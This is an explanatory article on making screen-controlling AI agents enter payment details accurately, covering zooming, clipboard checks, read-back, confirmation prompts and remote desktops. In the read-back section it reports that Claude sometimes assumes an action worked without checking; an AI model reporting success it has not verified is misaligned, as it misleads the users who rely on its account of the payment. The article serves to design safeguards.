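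Claude Code follows a similar order for whole tasks. It first tries a direct connection to the service, then a command or a browser extension, and uses screen control only if none of these works.

Selectable text in a scanned PDF may come from an earlier OCR run, so the agent should compare it with the page image before copying it.

### Zooming in before reading

With Anthropic's zoom tool, the model chooses a rectangle and the harness captures that part of the screen at full resolution. On the 4K screen, a region one-third of the screen's width and height fits into a 1,280×720 image without shrinking, so the letters keep their original height of 7 pixels.

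To zoom in, the harness has to capture the region again from the screen, because enlarging the shrunken screenshot wouldn't restore detail. Zoom is on by default in the August 2026 tool, but developers had to switch it on in the previous version.

Anthropic found that splitting screenshots into tiles didn't improve click accuracy. Zooming could still help a model read text, since a model can often find a large button without reading small characters.

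The main weakness is that the model normally decides when to zoom. If it confidently misreads an 8 as a 3, it won't zoom in to check. For account numbers, amounts and recipients, the harness should require a zoom every time. An extra image typically uses 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, which costs less than a cent at Opus 5.5's price.

### Copying and reading back

If the harness has no direct access to the text, the agent can select the account number, copy it and paste it into the form instead of reading and retyping it. But this can fail in less obvious ways. The selection may miss the last digit or include only one group of a number with spaces. If the copy command fails, the clipboard may still contain the previous supplier's account number, which would look valid in the form.

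To prevent this, the harness can clear the clipboard before copying and check afterwards that it contains the expected number of characters. Some systems restrict clipboard access. Claude Code, for instance, asks the user for permission.

After entering a value, the agent should read it back. Anthropic says Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and in its guide suggests prompting the model to inspect a new screenshot after each step. This can catch text in the wrong field or a missed keystroke, but not the error in the Petersen payment if the model compares the form only with the number it remembers.

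The check has to compare the form with the original source. If the supplier's record and the form are both available as text, ordinary code can check that the two strings are identical. If the source is only an image, the harness should zoom in on it and send the crop in a new request that doesn't contain the first reading. Code can then compare the new reading with the contents of the form.

This check is much weaker if the source itself is blurred, since the model may then make the same mistake again.

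### Confirmation before the final step

OpenAI's computer-use guide tells agents to ask the user immediately before deleting data, sending a message or confirming a financial transaction. It also tells them to "Never infer, guess, or fabricate sensitive data", and it counts financial information as sensitive. An agent that can read only seven of the eight digits in an account number should therefore ask the user for the number rather than guess the missing digit.

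Claude may return several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a number and pressing a button. Anthropic advises developers to check for confirmation before each action in the batch, because the whole transaction could otherwise finish before the user sees anything.

In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. The reduction could not be much larger at this confirmation rate, so OpenAI seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake when asked to confirm. If users missed a quarter of them, the reduction would be only about 69% (0.92 × 0.75).

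A useful confirmation request lets the user find the agent's mistake. "Pay Petersen €1,480.00?" omits the account number, so the user can't tell if it is wrong. A better request would show the payee, the amount and the account number entered in the form beside a full-resolution crop of the supplier's record. For new payees, it is safer for the user to type the account number from the crop before seeing the agent's version.

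The extra time is easy to justify for payments. If a clerk's minute costs €0.50 and the company can't recover €1,480.00 sent to the wrong account, a one-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong account is above about 1 in 3,000. Agents shouldn't ask about every harmless click, because people who are asked constantly may start approving requests without looking.

Some products try to keep agents from taking the riskiest actions. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, which it did in 94% of tests. Claude Code's screen control can view browsers and trading platforms but can't click or type in them. Anthropic also advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require "perfect precision".

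### When only a remote desktop is available

Many of these protections are unavailable if the accounting software runs on a remote desktop. The local computer may receive only a picture, with no page source or accessibility tree for the program, and the company may have disabled the shared clipboard. Zooming in locally can recover detail lost when the harness shrinks the screenshot, but not detail the remote connection has already removed.

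The best option is to run the harness on the remote computer, where it can capture the original screen and may have access to the program's text. Otherwise, the supplier's details may be available as an exported file. If neither is possible, the user can enlarge the text in the remote program and choose the connection's highest picture quality, though this may slow the connection.

If the account number remains unclear, the agent should leave that field empty for a person to fill in from the invoice or the company's supplier list. It can still open the right record and enter the amount, date and payment reference, though each of these also needs checking.
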